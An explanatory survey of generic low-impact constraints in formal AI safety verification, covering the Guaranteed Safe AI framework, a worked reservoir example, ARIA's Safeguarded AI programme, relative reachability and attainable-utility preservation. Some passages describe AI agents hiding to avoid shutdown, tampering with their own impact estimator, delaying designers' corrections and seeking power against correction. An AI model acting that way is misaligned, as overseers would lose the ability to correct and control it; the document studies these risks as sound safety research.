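# Generic low-impact constraints in formal safety specifications

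## What a formal safety proof covers and what it leaves out

A low-impact constraint is a generic limit on how much an AI system may change its surroundings. Its proponents hope it will also limit harms that nobody thought to list in advance. The idea has a particular use in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof rather than sample tests to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. A proof holds in every case that satisfies its assumptions but establishes nothing about matters outside them. An AI system that acts on rivers, power grids or hospitals affects many things its designers never wrote down, and a low-impact constraint is one proposed way to limit those effects.

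### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the current framework for this question. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures that users later find. They call instead for a quantitative guarantee with three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement, in the variables of the world model, of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, for instance by showing that a small change to an image doesn't change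 its label. To prove anything about a flood or an injury, engineers need a model of what the outputs cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues also define the parts in symbols. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeler may not know enough to settle on one distribution. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after each history of observations and actions. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

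Specifications of this kind can express more than a reward function can. They can refer to counterfactuals, and they can include hyperproperties, which apply to a set of trajectories as a whole rather than to each trajectory alone. They cannot contain a quantity without an upper limit, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have no reason to do more.

### A reservoir and seven daily releases

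The following case is invented, and much simpler than any real dam. An AI system proposes how much water to release from a reservoir on each of the next 7 days. Write x(t) for the volume after t days, w(t) for a day's inflow and u(t) for a day's release, all in millions of cubic meters. The world model is a single line:

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) − u(t)

The volume x starts at 500. Inflow can take any value between 8 and 12 each day, with no probabilities assigned, and the dam can release anything between 0 and 20. The specification requires x to stay between 450 and 550. This is a domain-specific property, meaning a requirement about named variables of this one application. The operator's current schedule releases 10 a day.

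A verifier for this problem needs only arithmetic. Let U(t) be the total release over the first t days. The lowest possible volume after t days is 500 + 8t − U(t), and the highest is 500 + 12t − U(t). A plan passes exactly when U(t) lies between 12t − 50 and 8t + 50 on every day of the week. The operator's schedule passes because the volume stays between 486 and 514. A plan that releases nothing fails on the fifth day, when high inflow could bring the volume to 560. Releasing 20 every day also fails on the fifth day, when low inflow would leave 440. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of what they provide, and this one earns the top rank because it gives a sound guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read and check.

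The model omits the temperature of the river below the dam, the fishery that depends on it, and the fact that the dam has both an upper and a lower outlet. These omissions are acceptable under the 2024 framework because none of them affects whether the volume stays between 450 and 550.

### How a valid proof can miss a harm

Suppose the AI system proposes to release 20 on the first day, nothing on the second, 20 on the third, and so on through the week. The verifier correctly accepts the plan, because the volume stays between 476 and 512. But if the dam is the river's only source, the riverbed runs dry on three days out of seven. The existing model can express a rule against this, since a minimum daily release is a condition on u, but nobody wrote that condition. This first gap, an unlisted harm that the model's variables can describe, is the easiest for a catch-all constraint to cover. A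 rule that keeps each day's release within 2 of the operator's 10 would reject the plan, even if the rule's author never thought about dry riverbeds.

Now suppose that the system keeps to the operator's schedule of 10 a day but draws the water through the lower outlet, where the operator uses the upper. In summer the water near the bottom of a deep reservoir is much colder than the water near the top, and a week of it could ruin a spawning season. The model has no variable for this difference, so the system's week and the operator's week are identical in it, and no condition on x, w and u can distinguish them. The harm is an unmodeled effect, a change in something the world model does not contain.

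Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. The proofs covered the software but did not model the electrical behavior of the memory cells.

Machine-learned world models have the same problem. Many are latent models, neural networks that compress sensor readings into an internal state and predict how that state will evolve. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the term "estimation gap" for cases in which the observations are insufficient to determine whether the system is currently violating a safety constraint. For example, a cooking robot whose only sensor is a color camera may be unable to tell whether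 something is overheating. The paper proposes adding other kinds of sensor data during training, which turns "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns" and improves safety even when the deployed robot has only its camera. The result is useful, but the experimenters had already named the constraint and could measure how much the model's state revealed about it, whereas nobody in the reservoir case has asked about temperature.

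The third gap is wrong dynamics, where the model contains the right variables but misdescribes how they change. If a storm brings an inflow of 30 a day for three days while the operator's schedule runs, the volume reaches 560, which is above the limit. The proof contains no error, but its premise about inflow was false. The 2024 framework has tools to quantify this gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per day, the reservoir's guarantee for the week falls from certainty to about 93%.

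Engineers can also check for errors in the dynamics model while the system runs. If an inflow gauge reads 30 when the model allows at most 12, the operator can switch to a backup controller. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends such checks and treats every safety conclusion as conditional on the assumptions behind it. But monitors often share sensors or internal state with the planner they watch, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, so one fault can disable both.

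Neither tool helps with the outlets. The model makes no prediction to compare with readings from a thermometer in the river, and the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound doesn't help because the model can be right about volume on all seven days while the fishery dies. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply for the inflow range, because the model states the numbers 8 and 12 and any hydrologist can dispute them. It is weaker for the outlets, because the model never mentions them and a reviewer would have to think of them unprompted.

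### Catch-all constraints and the relevance puzzle

Catch-all constraints come in several families:

- A deviation limit requires the system to keep events close to a baseline, such as inaction or current practice.
- An option-preserving constraint penalizes actions that change how well the system could pursue a range of other goals; the best-known version is attainable-utility preservation (AUP).
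- Limits on resources, reach and time cap what the system may use, what it may touch and how long it may operate.
- A predictability constraint rules out actions whose consequences the world model cannot predict with confidence.
- Screening and review, as in environmental impact assessment, put a proposal through a broad set of questions before anyone approves it.

Critics of all five argue that no generic constraint can make up for a variable missing from the specification, and that the only real fix is to add it.

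Dalrymple and colleagues partly allow for such constraints by describing "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient but not necessary for safety. Their example is a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. But their definition creates a difficulty for a constraint this broad, because it requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system that are "relevant to the safety specification". The model need not be "complete", since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. This works well for a limit on volume, where the specification determines what is relevant and the modeler can leave out the fish.

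Adding a requirement that the plan must not change the world much makes every effect relevant, including effects on the river's temperature, the fishery, the income of the people who fish, and whatever depends on that income. If the requirement is read literally, the world model must contain everything the plan could alter. Nobody can build such a model, and the framework was supposed to make it unnecessary. If "the world" means only x, w and u, the verifier can check the constraint, but the constraint no longer covers the harms that were the reason for adding it. *Towards Safe World Models* describes the representations inside learned models as "query-dependent", meaning that a state adequate for predicting reward may lack what a safety constraint needs. A catch-all constraint is an awkward case because it amounts to a query about everything.

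The formal notation makes the second horn of this dilemma precise. A specification ψ depends only on a policy and a world model. The reservoir model does not include the choice of outlet among its actions, so a week of releases through the upper outlet and a week through the lower one are the same policy, and any ψ gives them the same value. A better verifier or a better deviation measure (the rule that turns the difference between actual and baseline events into a number) would not change this.

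Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overapproximation where it is feasible, meaning that a modeler who does not know how a quantity behaves should allow for more behavior than can really occur. Suppose the modeler adds river temperature as a variable and lets it take any value after any release. The verifier can no longer prove that the temperature stays near normal under the AI system's plan or even the operator's own schedule, so the constraint forbids everything. To make the constraint useful, someone has to state how releases affect temperature, which is the domain knowledge the constraint was meant to replace.

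The option at the far end of their scale of world models is to have no model and require the specification to hold in every possible world. No limit on consequences can meet this requirement, because in some possible world even the usual release of 10 a day through the usual outlet kills the fishery. A limit on outputs can meet it. For example, a rule could keep each day's release between 9 and 11. Some of the hardware they propose comes close to this, such as chips that provably work only in a set place or for a set time. These guarantees are real, but they concern the device, and whether they keep the surroundings safe is a separate question.

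That leaves defenders of catch-all constraints with the narrow reading and an additional claim about the world, that plans which change the modeled variables little will usually change everything else little too. In its strict form, the claim assumes screening-off, meaning that an output affects the unmodeled world only through modeled variables, and the outlets violate that assumption. A looser, statistical form might still hold across most plans that people would propose. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason for caution even there. A proxy can track harm in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy, so they conclude that a specification for a strong planner may need to be highly accurate. A catch-all limit over three variables is a rough proxy, and how much that matters depends on how hard the AI system searches and what it is searching for.

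### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Its founding director was David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of a task and its safety requirements, search for proofs about an AI controller, and adapt the controller until the proofs succeeded. One example specification bounded the probability of injuries that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. The work covered tools, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

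Dalrymple's thesis called for tools to model "all the causal pathways" by which an AI deployed on a specific task might cause harm, an ambitious goal even when limited to one task. He also wanted the first applications to come from fields with a solid scientific consensus, good measurements and no extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. These criteria are sensible for a demonstration, but they favor fields where an important variable is least likely to be missing from the model, so success there would be only modest evidence that the approach works in harder ones.

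Nine research teams received funding under the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that he had halted the machine-learning area during its selection process because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without dedicated funding. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications, the category that includes reservoir controllers, and made cybersecurity the main field of application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. First-round teams are continuing their work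 until its scheduled end. Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis, added a political reason for the programme's change of direction: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making formal modeling and proof much cheaper. It has moved the £18 million once earmarked for machine learning into an open-source toolkit, and it is due to end in late 2027. It keeps much of the original approach to specifications, including the comparison with doing nothing and run-time checks on whether observations still fit the model. Its long list of possible domains includes water and wastewater operations.

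ARIA is funding cybersecurity first, with £22 million for eight projects. A rolling call offers further teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Under the terms on ARIA's funding page, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central partner attacks each system they verify. In its May 2026 call, ARIA promises proof that a system's behavior is "confined to its specification" (ARIA, 2026). This is more tractable for software than for a dam, because a program's permitted behaviors can be written in a formal language, and applicants must state their threat models and assumptions. Hardware can still behave in ways those assumptions don't cover, as Rowhammer shows. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some theory projects on general languages for world models and specifications as closed and others as active, including Alessandro Abate's at Oxford on the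 formal certification of AI agents in the world.

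## The case for limiting deviation from a baseline

Most instructions include an unstated request to leave everything else alone. A person who asks for coffee also wants the kitchen left as it was, but would never think to say so. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this the "do nothing else" part of a task. A designer could never list everything it covers, so supporters of deviation limits want to replace the list with one rule, that the system should keep events close to what would have happened anyway.

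### Don't disturb, restore

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is an early formal treatment. Its title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law, which forbids robots to injure people, but its examples are more mundane. In one, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes a user's only copies of some documents. In another, a road robot fills a pothole but leaves its steam roller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

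Weld and Etzioni propose two commands that a user can attach to any task. The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make a condition C false. A plan satisfies it if, after every action j and for every object θ to which C could apply,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here W₀ is the state of the world when the order arrives, Wⱼ is the state after action j, and ⊨ means that the condition holds in that state. Because the comparison is with the starting state, the agent is responsible only for violations it adds. If a private file was already readable by everyone, the agent need not fix it. Any set of these commands is also consistent, since an agent that does nothing violates none of them. For example, an agent can obey a demand to preserve both P and its opposite by not changing whether P holds.

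The second command, restore(C), lets the agent disturb C during the task if C holds again at the end. For example, an agent that searches old mail may decompress the files but must compress them again. Only the first command takes priority over the task. An agent that can free disk space only by deleting unarchived documents should refuse the order, but an agent whose task unavoidably leaves one file uncompressed may go ahead.

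The check takes little computation. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can drop the action or look for a way around the conflict, such as first copying a document to tape.

This efficiency depends on the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information, the effects of its actions are certain, and nothing else changes the world. Someone also has to write C, because the commands are general and must be filled in with the things the user cares about. A catch-all limit amounts to applying dont-disturb to everything and then relaxing it, because an agent that may change nothing can do no work. Weld and Etzioni also recognized that achieving a goal can require some disturbance, but they left open how much to allow.

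### Why one limit might cover many harms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contains the clearest argument for a general rule. In its example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or gouge the walls. An objective that scores one aspect of a large environment gives every other aspect a weight of zero, so an optimizer will cause major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

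Amodei and colleagues think a single penalty on "change to the environment" might limit side effects across many tasks. Side effects are probably bad on average, because the present state of things already reflects what people want; a vase, for example, is usually where someone chose to put it. Side effects are also similar from task to task, since a painting robot, a cleaning robot and a factory controller should all avoid knocking over furniture. Engineers could therefore build or train an "impact regularizer" once and reuse it. Amodei and colleagues add that a regularizer certified as safe on one task might be easier to certify on the next, which would be very useful in formal verification.

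The paper offers these as reasonable expectations and gives no measurements. The expectation about averages seems sound where people have spent years adapting to the status quo. If farms and a fishery have grown up around the reservoir's release of 10 a day, nearly any large departure will hurt somebody. The expectation is much weaker where the status quo is the problem, such as when a dam is slowly drying out a wetland. Amodei and colleagues concede that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that side effects everyone likes don't need to be prevented.

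An agent penalized for every difference from the initial state will try to prevent changes caused by nature and other people, as well as avoid causing changes itself. Later writers call this problem interference. To avoid it, most later proposals compare what happens with what would have happened without the system.

### A bounded goal minus a scaled penalty

The fullest construction of this kind is by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They had very powerful systems in mind, for which even "filter spam" could be a dangerous goal, since shutting down the internet would achieve it. They give the AI the utility function

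U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper bound on u, at a level the AI can approach without much difficulty, and no bound on R. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0 on both terms. An action then beats doing nothing only if R is below u/μ, so no success at the task can justify an impact above 1/μ. With an unbounded u, a large enough gain could pay for any amount of disruption.

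Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the "on" signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the signal's arrival and ¬X its failure, low impact means that the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. They would also seal the AI in a box so that people don't react just because it is running.

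The hard part is defining "not too different", because every action rearranges some particles and the differences spread. Some large consequences shouldn't count either. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter then tips a very close election, the effect is large, but many other trivial events could have tipped it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare predictions made in advance, and they offer four ways to do it.

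Their main proposal is to choose a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these count as the same. If V_w stands for the values in world w, then

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

If the only variable is whether the exchange closes up or down, and the probability of "up" is 0.52 without the AI and 0.55 with it, then R is 0.03.

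Another option is to consider a large set of utility functions, covering roughly everything people might care about, and measure the most that knowing the AI was on changes the expected value of any of them, given various other facts. If that change is small, the impact is low.

Impact can also be measured by how detectable it is. A 19th-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little effect on the present. An ideal reasoner could be given a random sample of data from, say, 50 years after the switch-on. The AI's impact is then measured by the smallest fraction of the data that would let the reasoner tell, at odds of ten to one, whether the AI had been on. An AI that remade the world would be detectable from a tiny sample, so the penalty has to rise as the fraction falls.

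The last approach compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions without requiring a choice of variables, because a powerful optimizer is expected to leave the future unusually concentrated. The standard measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite here because an event that is certain in one distribution is impossible in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded alternatives but admit that an AI might produce a formally similar distribution in which the world was still heavily optimized for u.

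They also worry that the AI computes the penalty R with its own probability estimates, so it might change the penalty by modifying its estimator. A proof-based framework can avoid this by having a separate verifier calculate the deviation, which leaves the AI no estimator to tamper with. The calculation then depends entirely on the verifier's world model.

### Relative reachability by hand

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced forecasts of the whole world with a narrower quantity, the set of states the agent can still reach. At each step the agent receives its task reward r minus β·d, where d measures the deviation from a baseline state and β sets the price. Their deviation measure is

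d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state y in the set S. In the simplest version, with deterministic actions, R(s; y) is 1 if the agent can get from s to y in any number of steps and 0 otherwise. (This R is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty.) The measure is then the fraction of all states that the agent can reach from the baseline state but not from the actual state.

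Suppose a room has two places, A and B, with one vase on the path between them. The agent is at A or B and the vase is whole or broken, so there are four possible states. In the baseline, the agent stays at A with the vase whole, and it can reach all four states because it can walk across and break the vase. If it smashes the vase on its way to B, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. The differences in reachability are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. Walking around the vase gives d = 0. With β = 10, breaking the vase carries a penalty of 5 points, so the agent will take any detour that loses fewer points.

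The older measure, which only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does somewhat better. Breaking m vases gives 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, or 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so the tenth vase adds only about a thousandth. Because d never exceeds 1, the penalty at any one step never exceeds β, so a large enough reward can outweigh any damage. Armstrong and Levinstein ruled out this trade by bounding u.

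Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on small grid puzzles. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Any push makes the exact starting state unreachable, so the older measure gave both routes the maximum penalty and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, it reached near-optimal scores, averaged over 20 runs. But they tuned β separately for each penalty and puzzle, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. That is fair in a proof of concept, but in a deployment with unforeseen harms, nobody would have the hidden measure to tune against.

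### From a penalty to a specification

All of these penalties trade impact against task reward. Krakovna and colleagues defend that choice, because a hard rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelet no matter how much anyone wanted it. A verifier, though, needs a condition that a plan either meets or fails. The do-nothing bound in Dalrymple's original Safeguarded AI thesis is such a condition. Its formula is:

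E over ω∼Ω of ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

For each ω, one complete way for all the unknowns to turn out, the verifier runs the world model twice. The first run puts the AI controller in S, the model's slot for a controller, and the second puts in a controller that does nothing. The verifier then looks for anyone in V, the set of people who might come to harm, who is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability that such a person exists must stay below one in ten thousand.

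The comparison is fair because both runs use the same ω. If a flood would injure a farmer whatever the controller did, the injury doesn't count against the AI. The test also works person by person, so rescues can't offset injuries. Suppose an AI at the dam prevents a flood that would have hurt ten people in 1% of cases, but in 0.02% of cases injures one person who would otherwise have been fine. Total injuries fall steeply, but the controller fails because 0.02% is twice the permitted level. This prevents one form of offsetting, in which a system makes up for a harm with an unrelated benefit, though some readers will find it too strict.

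The comparison with doing nothing is generic, but the predicate Harmed is not, because somebody has to define it in the variables of the world model. The phrase "a harmful outcome", which Ammann uses in version 2.0, also needs a definition. A true low-impact constraint limits change instead of harm.

For the reservoir, let x_AI(t) be the volume after t days under the AI system's plan. Let x_base(t) be the volume under the operator's schedule of 10 a day, with the same inflow in both cases. The limit is

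|x_AI(t) − x_base(t)| ≤ 5 on every day from t = 1 to t = 7

Both volumes start at 500 and receive the same inflow, so their difference is 10t − U(t), where U(t) is again the total release over the first t days. The plan passes if U(t) is always within 5 of 10t. By the seventh day the AI system must have released between 65 and 75, whereas the original specification allowed between 34 and 106. The earlier plan that dried out the riverbed now fails on the first day, when the difference is 10.

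Because the inflow cancels out, the proof also no longer depends on the assumption that inflow stays between 8 and 12, and it still holds during the three-day storm that invalidated the original guarantee. But this does little to protect the town below the dam. Under the operator's schedule, the storm raises the volume to 560, and a system that stays within 5 of that is still above the upper limit of 550.

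### Which variables, and how much each one counts

Critics reply that no neutral measure of change exists. Amodei and colleagues raise the point themselves with a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant feature of the room or as constantly changing. Likewise, the value of d for breaking the vase depends on how the state is described, even though the physical event is the same. Suppose the description also records which of three shelves the whole vase stands on, and the agent can move it freely among them. The room then has eight states, breaking the vase puts six of them out of reach, and d rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the description instead has one state for a whole vase and three for the debris (scattered, in a pile, in the bin), and the agent can move the pieces freely among those three, d falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

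The reservoir limit is just as sensitive. Consider releases of 15, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0 and 20. The running totals are 15, 15, 35, 35, 55, 55 and 75, against the operator's 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The reservoir volumes differ by exactly 5 every day, so the plan passes, but the river is dry three days out of seven. A tolerance of 4 would have required a release of at least 2 every day. Limiting the daily release to within 2 of the operator's 10 would also have stopped the plan, but that rule allows a release of 8 every day, which leaves the reservoir 14 above the baseline after a week. The choice of variable therefore depends on whether a person is worried about the riverbed or the lakeshore, so neither choice is generic.

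Armstrong and Levinstein propose using millions or billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that no single choice of variable matters much. Designers don't need to measure the variables or define them precisely. For example, the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers can be whatever comes down a particular wire. Designers should leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use. Each added variable multiplies the number of distinct outcomes, so it should rapidly become harder for the AI to do something drastic while satisfying every constraint.

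This is a good answer to the danger they had in mind. A system that is accumulating great power will probably disturb something on a list that long, and they stress that the measure has to catch it early, since an AI already in control could set the variables to any values it liked. The answer works less well for a modest harm like cold water from the lower outlet, which the measure will detect only if one of the billion variables lies downstream of the dam. It also takes a lot of work to verify. Their variables need no extra modelling because the AI is supposed to have a probability distribution over whole worlds already, but under the relevance rule of Dalrymple and colleagues, each new variable needs dynamics that somebody can defend.

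The weights raise a similar difficulty. Relative reachability counts every state equally, which few people would think is right, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. That would probably improve the measure, but it would also bring back the human judgments about what matters that the general limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Models with more variables than the goal mentions

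Models learned from data may soon supply variables with less human effort. For most of the history of automated planning, the same people wrote the model and the goal, so the model contained little that the goal didn't need. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that a learned model may have a large vocabulary that the person setting the goal has never read. They present this mainly as a risk, because that person may not know that a variable for spilled oil exists, may not think of oil, or may expect the planner to have common sense. But the same vocabulary lets a planner detect changes that no human asked about. In the simplest case, it can look for the plan that alters the fewest variables.

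A catch-all limit on deviation from a baseline works best when the model can predict a side effect that the goal leaves out. The goal-writer does not have to list side effects, because the model already contains the variables to limit. The limit cannot help with two other problems that Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar list in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*: a model with no variable for the side effect, and a model that wrongly rules the side effect out. They argue that every model of a complex setting is incomplete, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it, so these cases will persist.

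*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, tests how well counting changes works when the model includes the relevant variables. In its main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross oil, and the truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary planner changed 17 variables that the goal didn't mention and blocked the animals from all three places they might want to go. A planner told to change as few variables as possible reduced that number to 13 but still blocked all three places. A planner that tried to keep the animals' goals achievable blocked only one.

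Results on the other problems were mixed. The comparison covered twelve problems, two of which were copies of another with irrelevant objects added. In five of the twelve, ordinary plans blocked at least one goal. Changing fewer variables removed the blockage in four of those five, did not help the animals, and introduced a blocked goal in one problem where the ordinary plan had caused none. Klassen and colleagues call the improvement modest and possibly anecdotal. All the models were written by hand and deliberately included the relevant variables, so the promised benefit of learned vocabularies remains a conjecture.

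In the truck example, all changes counted equally, so oil on a square that no animal would ever cross counted as much as oil on the beaver's only path to the trees. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could give some variables more weight than others, but they preferred to count the goals that a plan makes unreachable for other agents. This required the experimenters to give the planner a list of goals the animals might have.

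## The case for preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable-utility preservation (AUP) randomly generates the goals to protect, so nobody has to write a list like the one Klassen and colleagues gave their planner. Its supporters argue that an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals has probably not destroyed much that people care about, even if nobody has told it what they care about.

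### The penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats the design of an AI agent as a game with many rounds. Designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct the function when they see what went wrong. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed, for example, a factory's most expensive machine. So in each round the agent should earn what reward it can while preserving its ability to optimize other reward functions, including the correct one, which nobody has written yet.

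The attainable value of a goal is the most reward an agent could expect to collect for that goal if it dropped everything else and pursued it from now on. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, by a discount factor γ a little below 1. Turner and colleagues write Q_i(s, a) for the attainable value of goal i when the agent is in state s, takes action a first, and only then switches to goal i. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

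R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · ( Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ) / ( Σ Q_i(s, ∅) )

Here R is the task reward, both sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the price of impact.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 10, 5 and 9 if it acts. The absolute changes are 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Dividing by 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 gives a penalty of 0.25. With a task reward of 1 and λ = 2, the action scores 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Doing nothing has no penalty, so if it also earns no reward, the agent acts.

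The three values add up to 24 with or without the action, so a rule based on the total would give a penalty of zero. A rule that counted only losses would give 3/24, or 0.125. Turner and colleagues also count gains, because only a penalty on gains discourages the agent from hiding to avoid being shut down. If its designers are about to switch it off, hiding raises nearly all its attainable values above what inaction would leave, since a switched-off agent can't achieve anything.

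Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure is a special case of this scheme, with one goal for each state and no penalty on gains. It must compare every state with every other, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs one value function per goal. A verifier would most naturally use AUP as a limit instead of a penalty, for example by requiring the ratio to stay below 0.3 at every step.

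### Why goals picked at random might protect the right one

The argument for attainable utility preservation (AUP) is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve unrelated goals will probably preserve its ability to achieve the right one too. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that requires a clean factory floor, as a broken machine does for everything it could have made.

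The room with one vase and two places, A and B, illustrates this. Suppose each of its four states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent takes a long view, so that a goal's attainable value is close to the reward of the best state the agent can reach and stay in. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all four states, and the best of four random rewards averages 4/5. After the vase breaks, the agent can reach only two states, and the best of two averages 2/3, so the average value falls by a sixth. For any one random goal, there is an even chance that the best state has a whole vase in it and that breaking the vase therefore lowers the goal's value. With five random goals, none of them written about vases, the chance that at least one loses value is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

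Changes that the agent can undo affect its ability to pursue other goals much less. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, taking at most k steps each way, then the attainable value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97 and k = 5, that limit is 4.7, while the maximum value of any goal is 33.3.

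As with relative reachability, the size of the penalty depends on how the environment is described. Randomly chosen goals also tend to miss narrow harms. In a model with a million states, an action that closes off 100 of them lowers the long-run value of only about one random goal in 10,000, even if those 100 are the only states in which a particular species survives. The argument works well for broad, irreversible damage but weakens as the damage becomes more specific.

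### A theorem about goals revealed later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem a penalty like AUP's might be solving. In their model an assistant sees the whole state of the world but doesn't know the goal it should pursue. It has only a probability distribution over goals the designer might have. At some random step t the designer reveals the true goal in full, and from then on the assistant pursues it optimally. Their theorem splits the value of any policy for the waiting period into two terms:

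(1 − γ) · E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ) ]

The sum runs from step 0 to step t. R̄ is the probability-weighted average of the possible goals, so the first term is the reward the assistant can expect before it learns the true goal. POWER is how well the assistant could do, averaged over the same goals, from the state it is in when it learns the true goal.

A second theorem covers the case where the chance of learning the goal is the same p at every step. The best policy then maximizes a reward for each state equal to (1 − p) times the state's average reward plus p times its average attainable value. Suppose one state has an average reward of 1 and an average attainable value of 20, and another has 2 and 5. With p = 0.1, the first state scores 2.9 and the second 2.3. With p = 0.01, they score 1.19 and 2.03. So an assistant that expects to learn the goal soon prefers the state that keeps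 more options open, while one that expects to learn it much later prefers the state with more immediate reward.

This argument for preserving options is clean, but it needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the assistant sees which one it is in, that every possible goal is a function of those states, and that somebody supplies a distribution over goals. It also assumes that the designer's message is complete and correct, and that its timing doesn't depend on anything the assistant does. The timing assumption excludes a real danger, because an assistant in the same world as its designer might find a way to delay the message. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it.

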